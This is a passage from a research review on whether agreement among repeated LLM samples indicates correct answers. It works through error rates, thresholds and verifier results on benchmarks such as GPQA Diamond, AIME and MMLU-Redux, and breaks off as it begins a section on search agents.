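The researchers chose the weight λ on a separate set of questions. The method needs one pass through the verifier, whereas comparing sampled answers across two models takes 10 to 20 generations per question. However, training both probes requires answers that someone has already marked.

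Adding a verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 and on inconsistent errors from 0.91 to 0.94. The table shows how the gain depended on the verifier when Qwen2.5 7B answered the questions.

| Verifier | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 | 0.883 |
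| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 | 0.951 |

Verifiers from the other model family helped more than verifiers of similar size from the same family, but size mattered most. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier on SciQ, the best λ was 1, which gives the 7B model no weight in the combined score. Much of the gain therefore comes from using a better verifier. Anyone who can run the 72B model could also ask it the questions directly, and on TriviaQA it made fewer than half as many errors as the 7B model. Combining the two is most useful when a small model already answers the questions and there is only enough compute for a large model to read those answers, not generate its own.

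### Ten repetitions of multiple-choice questions

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked every question ten times, not only those a model got wrong, so their results give the error rate among passing answers. They counted a question as passing if at least nine answers matched. The first question set was MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. The model had to begin its reply with the letter of the option it chose, and the researchers cut most replies off after three tokens (pieces of words), which left no room for reasoning.

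The table shows two small and three larger models, each at a low and a high temperature. The error rate before the check is the average over the ten repetitions. The share of errors that pass uses the researchers' marking, which counts a question that fails the check as right if the correct option was among the most frequent answers. These shares are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

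| Model | Temperature | Error rate before the check | Answers that pass | Share of errors that pass | Error rate among passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.3 | 51.5% | 74% | 65% | 45% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 1.0 | 53.5% | 34% | 19% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 35.5% | 79% | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 38.4% | 50% | 19% | 14% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.3 | 30.0% | 99% | 97% | 29% |
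| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1.0 | 32.1% | 98% | 94% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 19.5% | 98% | 95% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 19.5% | 94% | 80% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 17.4% | 96% | 88% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 17.7% | 87% | 59% | 12% |

Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models. However, inconsistency is useful for filtering out errors. At a temperature of 0.3, the consistency check lowered Llama 3 8B's error rate from 35.5% to 27%. It left Llama 3.3 70B's error rate almost unchanged because the larger model gave the same letter nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong.

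Raising the temperature made the check stricter. Suppose a model answering with one letter gives a wrong letter a probability of 80% and one other letter 20%. At a temperature of 1.0, the wrong letter passes, with at least nine of ten samples matching, 38% of the time. A temperature of 0.3 raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and then rescales them, so the wrong letter comes up 99% of the time and passes in more than 99% of cases, even though the model is equally unsure at both temperatures. The high temperature also rejects many right answers. It halved the error rate among Llama 3 8B's passing answers, to 14%, but only half of the questions passed.

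Except for the two small models at the high temperature, the shares of errors that pass are far higher than the 32% that Llama 3.1 70B reached on TriviaQA. The multiple-choice check is easier to pass because a letter can differ in only three ways, while a free answer can differ in many, and because it requires nine matches out of ten rather than sixteen out of sixteen. A model may also favour a particular position in the list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that shuffling the options changed the majority answer on many questions, so some of the agreement on multiple-choice tests does not reflect knowledge. Large models may also have seen the test questions in training, which would add consistent right answers and make the check look better than it is.

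The same researchers ran the test on MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam, but used only small models. Among the better models, answers that passed the check were wrong less often than answers overall. At a temperature of 0.7, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a version of Llama trained further on medical text, was wrong on 30% of all questions. Its answers passed the check on 60% of questions, and 21% of those answers were wrong. For weak models, answers that passed were sometimes wrong more often than answers overall. Mistral 7B Instruct at a temperature of 1.0 was wrong on 70% of all questions and on 81% of those that passed.

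Some of these results may be artefacts. The original Llama 7B passed the check on 16% to 20% of questions, depending on the temperature, and all of those answers were wrong. A model that always picked the same letter would get about a fifth of them right. The marking script may have treated replies with no readable letter as identical wrong answers, so those replies would have passed the check.

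## Agreement among fifty samples on graduate science and competition mathematics

Large models repeated nearly every answer on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Redux, and most of those answers were right. On harder questions, a model can repeat its answers just as often and be far less accurate. Kaihua Ding of the University of Pennsylvania measured this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a July 2026 audit of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano.

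The data came from coursework by 53 graduate students, who each took 25 questions from GPQA Diamond and 25 from AIME. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that outsiders could not answer them even with a web search. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each student compared two set-ups on the same questions: nano versus mini, mini versus GPT-4.1, or mini answering directly versus mini reasoning step by step. They drew 50 samples per question in each set-up at a temperature of 1.0, for 265,000 samples in all.

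An answer passes if at least 40 of the 50 samples agree on it. Fifty samples reveal much more about a model's preferences than the four answers in the finance study. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time will give it four times in a row in 24% of attempts, but at least 40 times out of 50 in only 8%. If it gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer will pass in 99% of attempts, so the check misses almost all errors this consistent.

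### Error rates on GPQA Diamond

Ding reports how many entries passed and how many of those were wrong. An entry is one student's 50 samples for one question in one set-up, and the entry's answer is the most common answer among those samples. The last two columns are calculated from these rounded figures, so they could be off by a point or two.

| Model | Base error rate | Entries that pass | Error rate among passing answers | Share of errors that pass | Share of right answers that pass |
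|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 42% | 63% |
| Mini (students comparing it with nano) | 49% | 67% | 43% | 59% | 75% |
| Mini (students comparing prompts) | 48% | 59% | 39% | 48% | 69% |
| Mini, step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 39% | 73% |
| Mini (students comparing it with GPT-4.1) | 48% | 62% | 36% | 46% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 71% | 83% |

Overall, 52% of GPT-4.1's answers were wrong, as were 48% of those that passed the check. Passing multiplied the odds of an error by only 0.85, compared with 0.65 in the finance study and 0.54 for mini reasoning step by step. The margin of error on the 48% runs from 40% to 56%, which includes the overall rate of 52%. The check did carry some information, because agreement among GPT-4.1's samples had a weak positive correlation with correctness (0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

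The three rows for mini with direct answers describe the same model on overlapping questions, yet the error rate among passing answers ranges from 36% to 43%. Different students wrote the prompts and sampled different questions, so a gap of this size between two models may not reflect a real difference between them.

### Why the largest model does worst

In the students' comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on the same questions, GPT-4.1 had higher average agreement (89% against 82%), but its most common answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%).

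GPT-4.1 passed the check on 77% of entries but was right on only 48%, so at least 29% of all entries must have passed with a wrong answer. Even if the check had never rejected a right answer, 38% of the passing answers would have been wrong. The table shows an error rate of 48% among passing answers, which is closer to the 52% error rate without any check than to this best case.

Ding suggests that the cause may be the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. This training can concentrate the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Ding did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with Huang and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models, in which the tuned models made many times more high-confidence errors.

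The pattern also matters for systems that use agreement to choose between models. Ding simulated one that asks a cheap model first and passes the question to a larger one if the samples disagree. Its accuracy peaked at 36%, below the 40% from using mini for every question, because the hard questions went to GPT-4.1. Ding labels these figures as GPQA results, but they are close to the averages over both question sets. Agreement was more useful for saving money. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers settled used an average of 20 samples per question instead of 50, without changing the error rate of the most common answer.

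### Competition mathematics

AIME was harder for all three models, and GPT-4.1's most common answer was right only 17% of the time. Agreement was a better guide to correctness there than on GPQA, and wrong numbers are less likely to coincide than wrong multiple-choice letters. The correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 across set-ups, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, and GPT-4.1 again had the lowest figure.

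Ding's paper does not give the error rate among high-agreement AIME answers, but the released data do. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58% of the fifth of GPT-4.1's AIME entries with the highest agreement were wrong, compared with 83% of all its entries. For mini with direct answers, 26% of the most consistent fifth were wrong, compared with 69% overall. The check is far more informative on AIME, but most of GPT-4.1's most consistent answers are still wrong because so few of its answers were right to begin with.

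Some of the agreement on AIME may be among replies without a readable answer. Ding counted such replies as incorrect, and reports that high-agreement errors on AIME were often unreadable and seldom agreed on one wrong integer.

### Reasoning step by step

When prompts told mini to work through a question before answering, the share of GPQA entries that passed stayed at 59%, but the error rate among them fell from 39% to 28%, the lowest in the table. Mini's base error rate also dropped, from 48% to 42%, which would have lowered the error rate among passing answers to about 33% if agreement had been no more informative than before. The other five points or so come from agreement tracking correctness better.

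The evidence for the extra five points is weak. The correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, but the increase is within the margin of error, and the correlation barely rose on AIME. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is stronger, since single samples were right about seven percentage points more often on both question sets.

### Shuffled options

Ding used 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, to measure how much a preference for certain letters adds to agreement. Ding drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same option in all three orders on 56% of the questions, and mini's on 35%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time before and after shuffling, compared with 25% for an even spread.

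Accuracy also fell, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. Ding reads this as a sign that part of the agreement comes from the position of the answers. But a preference for certain letters would not by itself lower accuracy, because the right answers were spread evenly over the letters both before and after the options were shuffled. The margins of error overlap for mini, so its drop may be partly due to chance.

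Shuffling could serve as a stricter check that passes an answer only if it stays the same in every order. Ding doesn't report how many of these stable answers were wrong, but the published figures imply a minimum for GPT-4.1. It kept the same answer on about 27 of the 48 questions. It was right on only about 19 questions in the shuffled orders, so no more than about 19 of the stable answers could be right. At least eight of the 27, or 30%, were therefore wrong.

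### Errors that came back for every student

Several students ran most of the questions independently, so comparing their results can show whether a high-agreement error happened by chance in one student's run. Ding counted a question as confidently wrong for a student if agreement was at least 80% and no more than 30% of the samples were right. For GPT-4.1, 50% of the GPQA questions were confidently wrong for at least one student, and 28% were confidently wrong for every student who ran them. For nano and mini, between 8% and 15% were confidently wrong for every student who ran them. On two questions whose correct answer is B, every student's samples settled on C in more than one set-up.

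The 28% overstates how often errors recurred, because some questions had only one student. GPT-4.1 answered 182 GPQA questions in these data, so 28% is about 51 questions. The counts that Zhang, Tang and colleagues publish from the same files imply that up to 29 questions had only one run, which was wrong. If all 29 were among the 51, only 22 questions, or 12%, were confidently wrong for two or more students. The true share is between 12% and 28%.

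### Three Claude models

Ding then repeated the GPQA test on three models from Anthropic, with 48 questions and ten samples per question. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 20% and Claude Opus 4.7 36%. As with OpenAI's models, the largest was the most consistent but not the most accurate. Opus reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions, and its most common answer was right on 58%, compared with 63% for Sonnet.

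Opus passed on about 42 questions, and about 15 of those answers (36%) were wrong. These made up three quarters of its roughly 20 errors. With so few questions, the margin of error on the 36% runs from roughly 23% to 51%, and the ranking of the three models could easily change with different questions. Ding calls the check exploratory and could not control the temperature or stop the models from reasoning internally before they answered.

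Ding used the same test to measure how often two companies' models make the same mistake, comparing each Claude model with GPT-4.1 on 46 questions. The expected rate in the last column accounts for each model's preferences among the wrong letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
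| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The difference for Opus could be due to chance, since it is based on 12 questions. GPT-4.1 was consistent on the shared errors, with average agreement of 84% to 93% depending on the Claude model.

The table also gives a rough error rate for a check that passes an answer only when two companies' models agree. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave the same answer on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%). With Opus, six of those shared answers were wrong, so the error rate among passing answers was between 21% and 27%, about half the rate when GPT-4.1 agreed with itself. With Haiku, it was between 34% and 45%. A second model therefore removes many errors that remain after fifty samples, but it has to be a strong model.

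### Scores well below the published ones

All these rates depend on how often the models were wrong overall, which was unusually often. An independent evaluation quoted in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* put GPT-4.1 at 67% on GPQA Diamond, mini at 66% and nano at 49%, and OpenAI's figures for the two larger models were within a point of these. All three scored lower in the coursework, where GPT-4.1 was right on 48% of entries, mini on about 52% and nano on 40%, though GPT-4.1 and mini were still close.

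The students' prompts could explain these results. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not log which version of each model they used or when. To check, Ding reran GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 questions, with one fixed prompt, 20 samples each and a logged version of both models. GPT-4.1 passed the consistency check on 81% of questions and mini on 63%, and each was right on 48%. The difference in agreement is therefore real, and the low accuracy under prompts that ask for a direct answer apparently is too. Mini reached 58% when students let it reason, which closes about half of the gap to its published score.

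If GPT-4.1 had been wrong on 33% of questions, as in the independent evaluation, and passing had still multiplied the odds of an error by 0.85, about 30% of its passing answers would have been wrong. For someone using the model with a good prompt, 30% is a better guess than 48%, though the relationship between agreement and errors could also be different under such a prompt.

The gap is wider for Claude. *GPQA Diamond*, a table of published scores from There's AI For That, lists Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.7 as 94.2%, which means 11 or 12 errors in the whole set of 198 questions. Ding counted about 20 errors in 48 of those questions, more than Anthropic's total for the whole set, so the two tests must have run the model differently. Ding's Claude figures are best read as a comparison within that set-up, not as a measure of how Opus 4.7 performs in normal use.

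### Reasoning models

GPT-4.1 answers without reasoning at length first, unlike most leading models of 2026. The closest published test on the same two question sets is Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made wrong answers rarer but more likely to match each other. The table gives the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right, and the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match.

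| Question set and model | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on | Wrong answers match, off | Wrong answers match, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen3 8B | 47% | 34% | 65% | 77% |
| GPQA, Qwen3 32B | 39% | 27% | 61% | 74% |
| AIME, Qwen3 8B | 80% | 17% | 14% | 26% |
| AIME, Qwen3 32B | 79% | 14% | 10% | 19% |

Reasoning probably reduces the share of answers that are wrong but pass the agreement check, slightly on GPQA and by a lot on AIME, even though a larger share of the remaining errors passes. For the 8B model, the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that pass falls from 31% to 26% on GPQA and from 11% to 4% on AIME. This product is only a rough guide, because Althoubi averages the two rates over different sets of questions and doesn't report how many high-agreement answers were wrong. On GPQA, agreement predicted correctness about equally well with and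 without reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.74 for the 8B model and 0.77 for the 32B model.

The strongest models now make so few errors on GPQA that few of their answers can be wrong and still pass a consistency check. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 96.0% according to Vellum, a software company that summarised the launch figures. That is about eight errors in 198 questions, so at most 4% of all its answers can be wrong and pass. This share would be 2.8% if 71% of its errors passed, as for GPT-4.1 in the coursework, and 2.4% if 60% passed, as Zhang and colleagues at Vanguard found on finance questions. In both cases, the error rate among passing answers would be slightly higher, because the check would also reject some right answers.

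Eight errors are too few to measure what share passes the consistency check, and some may not be errors. Ding found that a minority of GPQA questions looked ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key. For one of them, the keyed answer is B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D.

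## What stricter checks remove and what they leave

Almost half of the answers that GPT-4.1 gave in at least 40 of 50 samples on GPQA were wrong. A stricter check might do better, and different ways of making a check stricter remove different errors. Someone testing the answer "Sydney" could require ten matching answers out of ten instead of eight, draw a hundred samples instead of ten, or add another kind of question, such as one about the negation.

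### Errors that survive every repetition

Suppose that a share s of a model's wrong answers is stable, meaning that they pass every check of a given kind. Each of the other wrong answers passes any single check with probability q. After k checks, the share of errors that pass is

m = s + (1 − s)·q^k

Right answers can fail too. If each passes any single check with probability a, a share a^k of them passes all k checks. Putting a^k in place of a in the earlier formula for the error rate among passing answers, where e is the base error rate, gives

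r = e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)·a^k)

The table uses invented values. The base error rate is 10%, and half the errors are stable. The other errors have a 50% chance of passing one check, and right answers have a 97% chance.

| Checks | Share of errors that pass | Share of right answers that pass | Error rate among passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 75% | 97% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 52% | 86% | 6.3% |
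| 10 | 50% | 74% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 50% | 54% | 9.3% |

The first few checks catch most of the unstable errors. After five checks, nearly every remaining error is stable, so further checks reject almost only correct answers. From the 23rd check onwards, answers that pass are wrong more often than unchecked answers.

That rise happens only because every right answer can fail each check. If the model has learned some facts well, some right answers are stable too. Suppose 90% of right answers are stable and the rest pass each check 70% of the time, so that 97% again pass the first check. The error rate then falls to 5.9% after five checks and settles at 5.8%. In general, if s and t are the shares of wrong and right answers that are stable, many checks multiply the odds of an error by s/t. Extra checks eventually stop helping but do little harm, provided that right answers are stable more often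 than wrong ones. If wrong answers are stable more often, a very strict check is worse than none.

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent and that all unstable errors have the same chance of passing. If half of these errors pass each check 90% of the time and the other half pass 10% of the time, the average pass rate is still 50%, but 30% of the errors survive five checks instead of 3%. Real errors therefore disappear more slowly than the formula predicts.

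Checks are less independent when they share reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined rules that read a model's answer at several points along one chain of reasoning and stop when the readings agree. Each reading includes the reasoning before it, so an early mistake affects them all. A preregistered search through stricter versions, which required longer runs of agreement or a minimum amount of reasoning, did not solve the problem.

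Any measured share of errors that pass a check is an upper limit on s, because some of those errors would fail a longer check. With Tan and colleagues' sixteen-answer rule, the limit on trivia is 5% to 32%, depending on the model. With the four answers used in Zhang and colleagues' finance study, it is about 60%.

### Raising the threshold

Requiring more matching answers works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, asked Llama 3 70B each arithmetic problem fifty times without letting it show its work. As they raised the number of matching answers required, the error rate among passing answers fell from 39% to 12% on multiplication and from 52% to 35% on expressions with several operations.

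They explain such results by how often the model gives one particular wrong answer to a question. Among samples that give either the right answer or that wrong one, let δ be the share that give the wrong one. The odds that n identical answers are wrong rather than right are then (δ / (1 − δ))^n. For ten identical answers, those odds are 1 to 58 at δ = 0.4 and 58 to 1 at δ = 0.6. Requiring more agreement makes it more likely that the passing answer is the one the model gives more often, whether or not it is right.

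In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) work out when an agreement threshold can guarantee a right answer. If, on every question, the most common wrong answer accounts for at most 1/L of the model's wrong answers, then no wrong answer can have more than 1/L of all answers, and any answer above that share must be right. If wrong answers always split evenly between two alternatives, L is 2 and agreement above 50% is enough. If they all fall on one alternative, L is 1 and no threshold gives a guarantee.

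Khanbayov and Kurban estimated L for three models that read charts. Among questions whose most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 75% to 67%. On half of those questions, the wrong answers were at least as concentrated as at the median, so the guarantee needs an equal or higher threshold. Calculating L also requires an answer key, so they suggest measuring it on questions with known answers and using the resulting threshold elsewhere. That threshold could be too low if errors are more concentrated on the new questions. In the finance study, the share of errors that passed the same rule ranged from 48% to 83% across question sets.

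A model's wrong answers can also become less scattered, which makes agreement thresholds less useful. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own most common answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs. They argue that rewarding agreement concentrates the wrong answers, so a higher threshold is needed.

### Drawing more samples

Agreement measured from a few samples tends to be too high, because the most common answer leads partly by chance. A model that is evenly split between two answers has a true agreement of 50%, but its measured agreement averages 69% with four samples and 56% with fifty.

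Drawing more samples makes the same agreement threshold stricter. An answer that the model gives 70% of the time rarely reaches 80% agreement in fifty samples, whether it is right or wrong. Once there are enough samples to estimate how often the model gives each answer, drawing more changes little.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the same limit for majority voting. The vote settles on the model's most common answer within a few dozen samples, and if that answer is wrong, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. Bay and Yearick also calculate that, for estimating a model's overall accuracy, n samples per question are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two samples of the same question being right. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand samples are equivalent to about ten. They found that this correlation comes from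 some questions being harder than others. For any one question, one sample barely helps predict the next, so fifty samples are close to fifty independent draws from the model's fixed distribution of answers to that question.

When the majority vote is wrong, the right answer is often missing from the samples altogether. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 samples for each of 150 questions from three models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the samples could have found it, although a consistency check would still reject some of those votes because the wrong answers differed.

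### Sixty-four samples on graduate science

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested thresholds on two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. A single sample was right 34% of the time for Qwen and 27% for Llama, compared with 25% for guessing. The table groups the questions by the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

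| Agreement | Qwen: questions | Qwen: most common answer wrong | Llama: questions | Llama: most common answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 66.1% | 79 | 69.6% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 72.3% | 84 | 66.7% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 47.5% | 35 | 71.4% |
| All | 198 | 63.1% | 198 | 68.7% |

For Qwen, a rule requiring 75% agreement would pass 22% of the errors and 42% of the right answers, which roughly halves the odds that a passing answer is wrong. For Llama, it would pass 18% of the errors and 16% of the right answers, so passing is not useful evidence that an answer is right. Llama's 71.4% is based on only 35 questions, with a margin of error from about 55% to 84%. Llama's knowledge of these subjects was also so limited that it gave few consistent right answers for a check to find.

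Bahuguna also tried a rule that draws four or eight samples and returns their most common answer if agreement reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it votes over 64 samples. None of the 22 settings, with thresholds from 0.50 to 1.00, was meaningfully more accurate than always voting over 64. At one typical setting, Qwen answered 36.8% of questions correctly with the rule and 36.9% with 64-sample voting, though the rule used only about 40 samples per question.

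This is weaker evidence against thresholds than it sounds. With four samples, agreement can only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the 22 settings amount to eight different rules. The finance study's threshold sweep had the same problem. More importantly, Bahuguna's rule always returns an answer, usually the one the model favours, whichever branch it takes. It therefore can't show what would happen if a developer withheld the answers that fell below the threshold. The table comes closer to testing that, and in it a high threshold did help Qwen.

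#### Differences between subjects

Bahuguna reports results by subject for a different measure, the share of questions on which voting over 64 samples was less accurate than one sample. For example, if the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but the vote is almost never right.

| Subject | Questions | Voting hurts Qwen | Voting hurts Llama |
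|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 19 | 36.8% | 42.1% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Physics | 86 | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| All | 198 | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Voting hurt Qwen more often in chemistry than in physics, but the rates were almost the same for Llama. The 19 biology questions are too few for a reliable rate. These rates don't measure how many passing answers were wrong in each subject, because voting can't hurt on a question the model always gets wrong. Voting raised overall accuracy slightly, to 36.9% for Qwen and 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose more on the minority of questions that voting helped than it fell on the others.

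#### Unanimous answers and confident dissenters

In a second run, Qwen answered every question another 64 times, and Bahuguna recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter. Excluding the 3% of samples without a usable measurement, Qwen was right every time on two questions and wrong every time on ten. If it repeated the same wrong answer on each of those ten, a rule requiring unanimity would pass 12 questions and 83% of those answers would be wrong, compared with 63% before any check. The true figure could be much lower, since Qwen's wrong answers to a question may have varied. Still, Qwen was so rarely right every time that the strictest rule could easily do more harm than a looser one, as the survival formula predicts when s exceeds t.

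Counting only the samples in which the model was confident would not have helped on a given question, because right samples were no more confident than wrong ones. Even samples that disagreed with Qwen's most common answer typically favoured their own letter over the next best by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna suggests that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability reveals little.

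### How much wrong agreement a fixed preference explains

Bahuguna could not explain why agreement was such a poor guide to correctness. Lizhuo Zhang and colleagues investigated this using the coursework data from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, where each run is one student's 50 samples for one question. They looked only at runs whose most common answer was wrong, and asked how much of the agreement would arise if the model had a fixed preference on each question.

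They begin with an index of agreement on wrong answers:

Γ = (average agreement in wrong runs) / d, where d = (1 − p) / (C − 1)

Here p is the accuracy of a single sample and C is the number of possible answers, so d is the share each wrong answer would get if errors were spread evenly. GPT-4.1 was right on 47.4% of GPQA samples, which leaves 52.6% for the three wrong options, so d is 17.5%. Its index of 4.94 means that in a typical wrong run about 87% of the samples gave the same wrong answer.

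For each wrong run, they then used the other runs of the same question to estimate the probability that the model gives each answer. They simulated new runs by sampling answers independently with those fixed probabilities, kept the simulated runs whose most common answer was wrong, and recalculated the index. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the simulation gave 4.51, about 91% of the observed index. When they instead spread the wrong answers evenly over the options, it gave only 2.14. Most of the agreement therefore came from the model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question.

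Across the four combinations of model and prompt, fixed preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the index on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on the competition mathematics of AIME, so something beyond a fixed preference seemed to make wrong runs agree on AIME. To investigate, Lizhuo Zhang and colleagues collected new data from five open models, with four runs of 32 samples per question and one fixed set-up. In these data, fixed preferences reproduced 100% to 106% of the index in all ten combinations of model and question set. The excess over 100% comes from estimating each preference from only three other runs.

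Separate random draws with the same prompt should give a result near 100%, so such a result mostly confirms that nothing else links the samples. The shortfall in the GPT-4.1 data may have arisen because each student wrote a different prompt. On the same question, the model may have favored one wrong number under one prompt and a different one under another, in which case the average over the other runs would understate how concentrated each run was. When the simulation allowed preferences to vary between runs, it produced more agreement on AIME than the researchers had observed. They acknowledge that the data can't separate this explanation from a real difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models.

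They also measured how often the most common answer was wrong among the fifth of runs with the highest agreement.

| Model | Question set | Wrong, all runs | Wrong, top fifth by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 52% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | 48% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | GPQA | 42% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 83% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | AIME | 69% | 26% |
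| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | AIME | 56% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | AIME | 77% | 41% |

Every error rate is lower in the top fifth, but none is below 17%. The top groups contain 92 to 445 runs, so the error rates for the smaller ones have margins of error of about eight to ten points.

In the first three GPQA rows, the top group consists only of runs in which all 50 samples agreed. For GPT-4.1, this "fifth" is half of all runs, because 227 of its 450 were unanimous. Raising the threshold from 40 matching samples to all 50, the strictest possible, lowered GPT-4.1's error rate among passing answers from 48% to 41%, and mini's from 28% to 17% when it reasoned step by step. Mini's pass rate also fell, from 59% of runs to 22%.

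The same counts give rough values for the survival formula. GPT-4.1 was unanimous on 40% of its wrong runs and 62% of its right ones. The figures were 18% and 48% for mini answering directly, and 9% and 31% for mini reasoning step by step. Right answers were more stable than wrong ones in all three set-ups, so the stricter check helped in each, though least for the largest model.

### Adding another kind of question

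Drawing more samples or raising the threshold doesn't remove stable errors. A different kind of question can reduce s, because a model that repeats an answer may contradict it when the question is reworded or negated. In the version of the worked example where 90% of right answers are stable, repetition alone can't lower the error rate below 5.8%. If a new kind of question caught half of the stable errors, that limit would drop to 3.0%. If it also rejected a fifth of the stable right answers, the limit would be 3.7%.

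The coursework data suggest that changing the prompt catches some stable errors. Lizhuo Zhang and colleagues paired two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the same question, taken from different groups of students. The most common answer differed between the two runs on 40% of GPQA questions. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one run agreed, the other run's most common answer was different 17% of the time. At least one answer in each such pair must be wrong, yet drawing more samples with the first prompt would almost never have revealed the conflict. The 17% has a wide margin of error, from 9% to 26%, and the groups may have differed in more than their prompts. On AIME, the most common answers differed on 82% of questions, but wrong numbers vary so much there that this figure is weaker evidence about firm answers.

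Khanbayov and Kurban made a cleaner comparison, because they used program-drawn charts whose right answers were known exactly. They redrew each chart in eight styles without changing the data, and compared the models' answers with eight answers sampled from one unchanged chart. For all three models, redrawing gave more accurate majority answers, and agreement across styles was a better guide to which answers were right than agreement across repeated samples. Plotting software affected the answers more than twice as much as any other style feature, so varying only fonts or colours would have been a much weaker check. The charts were synthetic, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

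*Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023) also found more inconsistency when questions were reworded than when they were repeated. It tested two early chatbots, Bard and ChatGPT, on 122 common misconceptions. When the researchers repeated the same question, Bard gave a mix of correct, incorrect and other responses to about 15% of the misconceptions, and ChatGPT did so for about 30%. With four rewordings, the figures were 44% and 45%. Much of the increase may have come from right answers that changed, since rewording also lowered accuracy.

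The gain is less clear for stronger models. In the finance study, checking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with paraphrased questions let through about as many wrong answers as repeating the question with different reasoning instructions.

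## Agents, program code, data analysis and clinical questions

Most of the studies so far compared short answers, where it is usually clear whether two answers match. When a model produces a chain of actions, a program or a list of genes, whoever runs the check must first decide what counts as the same output, and that choice affects which errors pass. Two runs can reach the same answer through different actions, and two programs can share almost no text but always return the same result.

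### Agents that search for an answer

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents built on four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several texts. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. An agent could search the titles, read a paragraph or finish with an answer.

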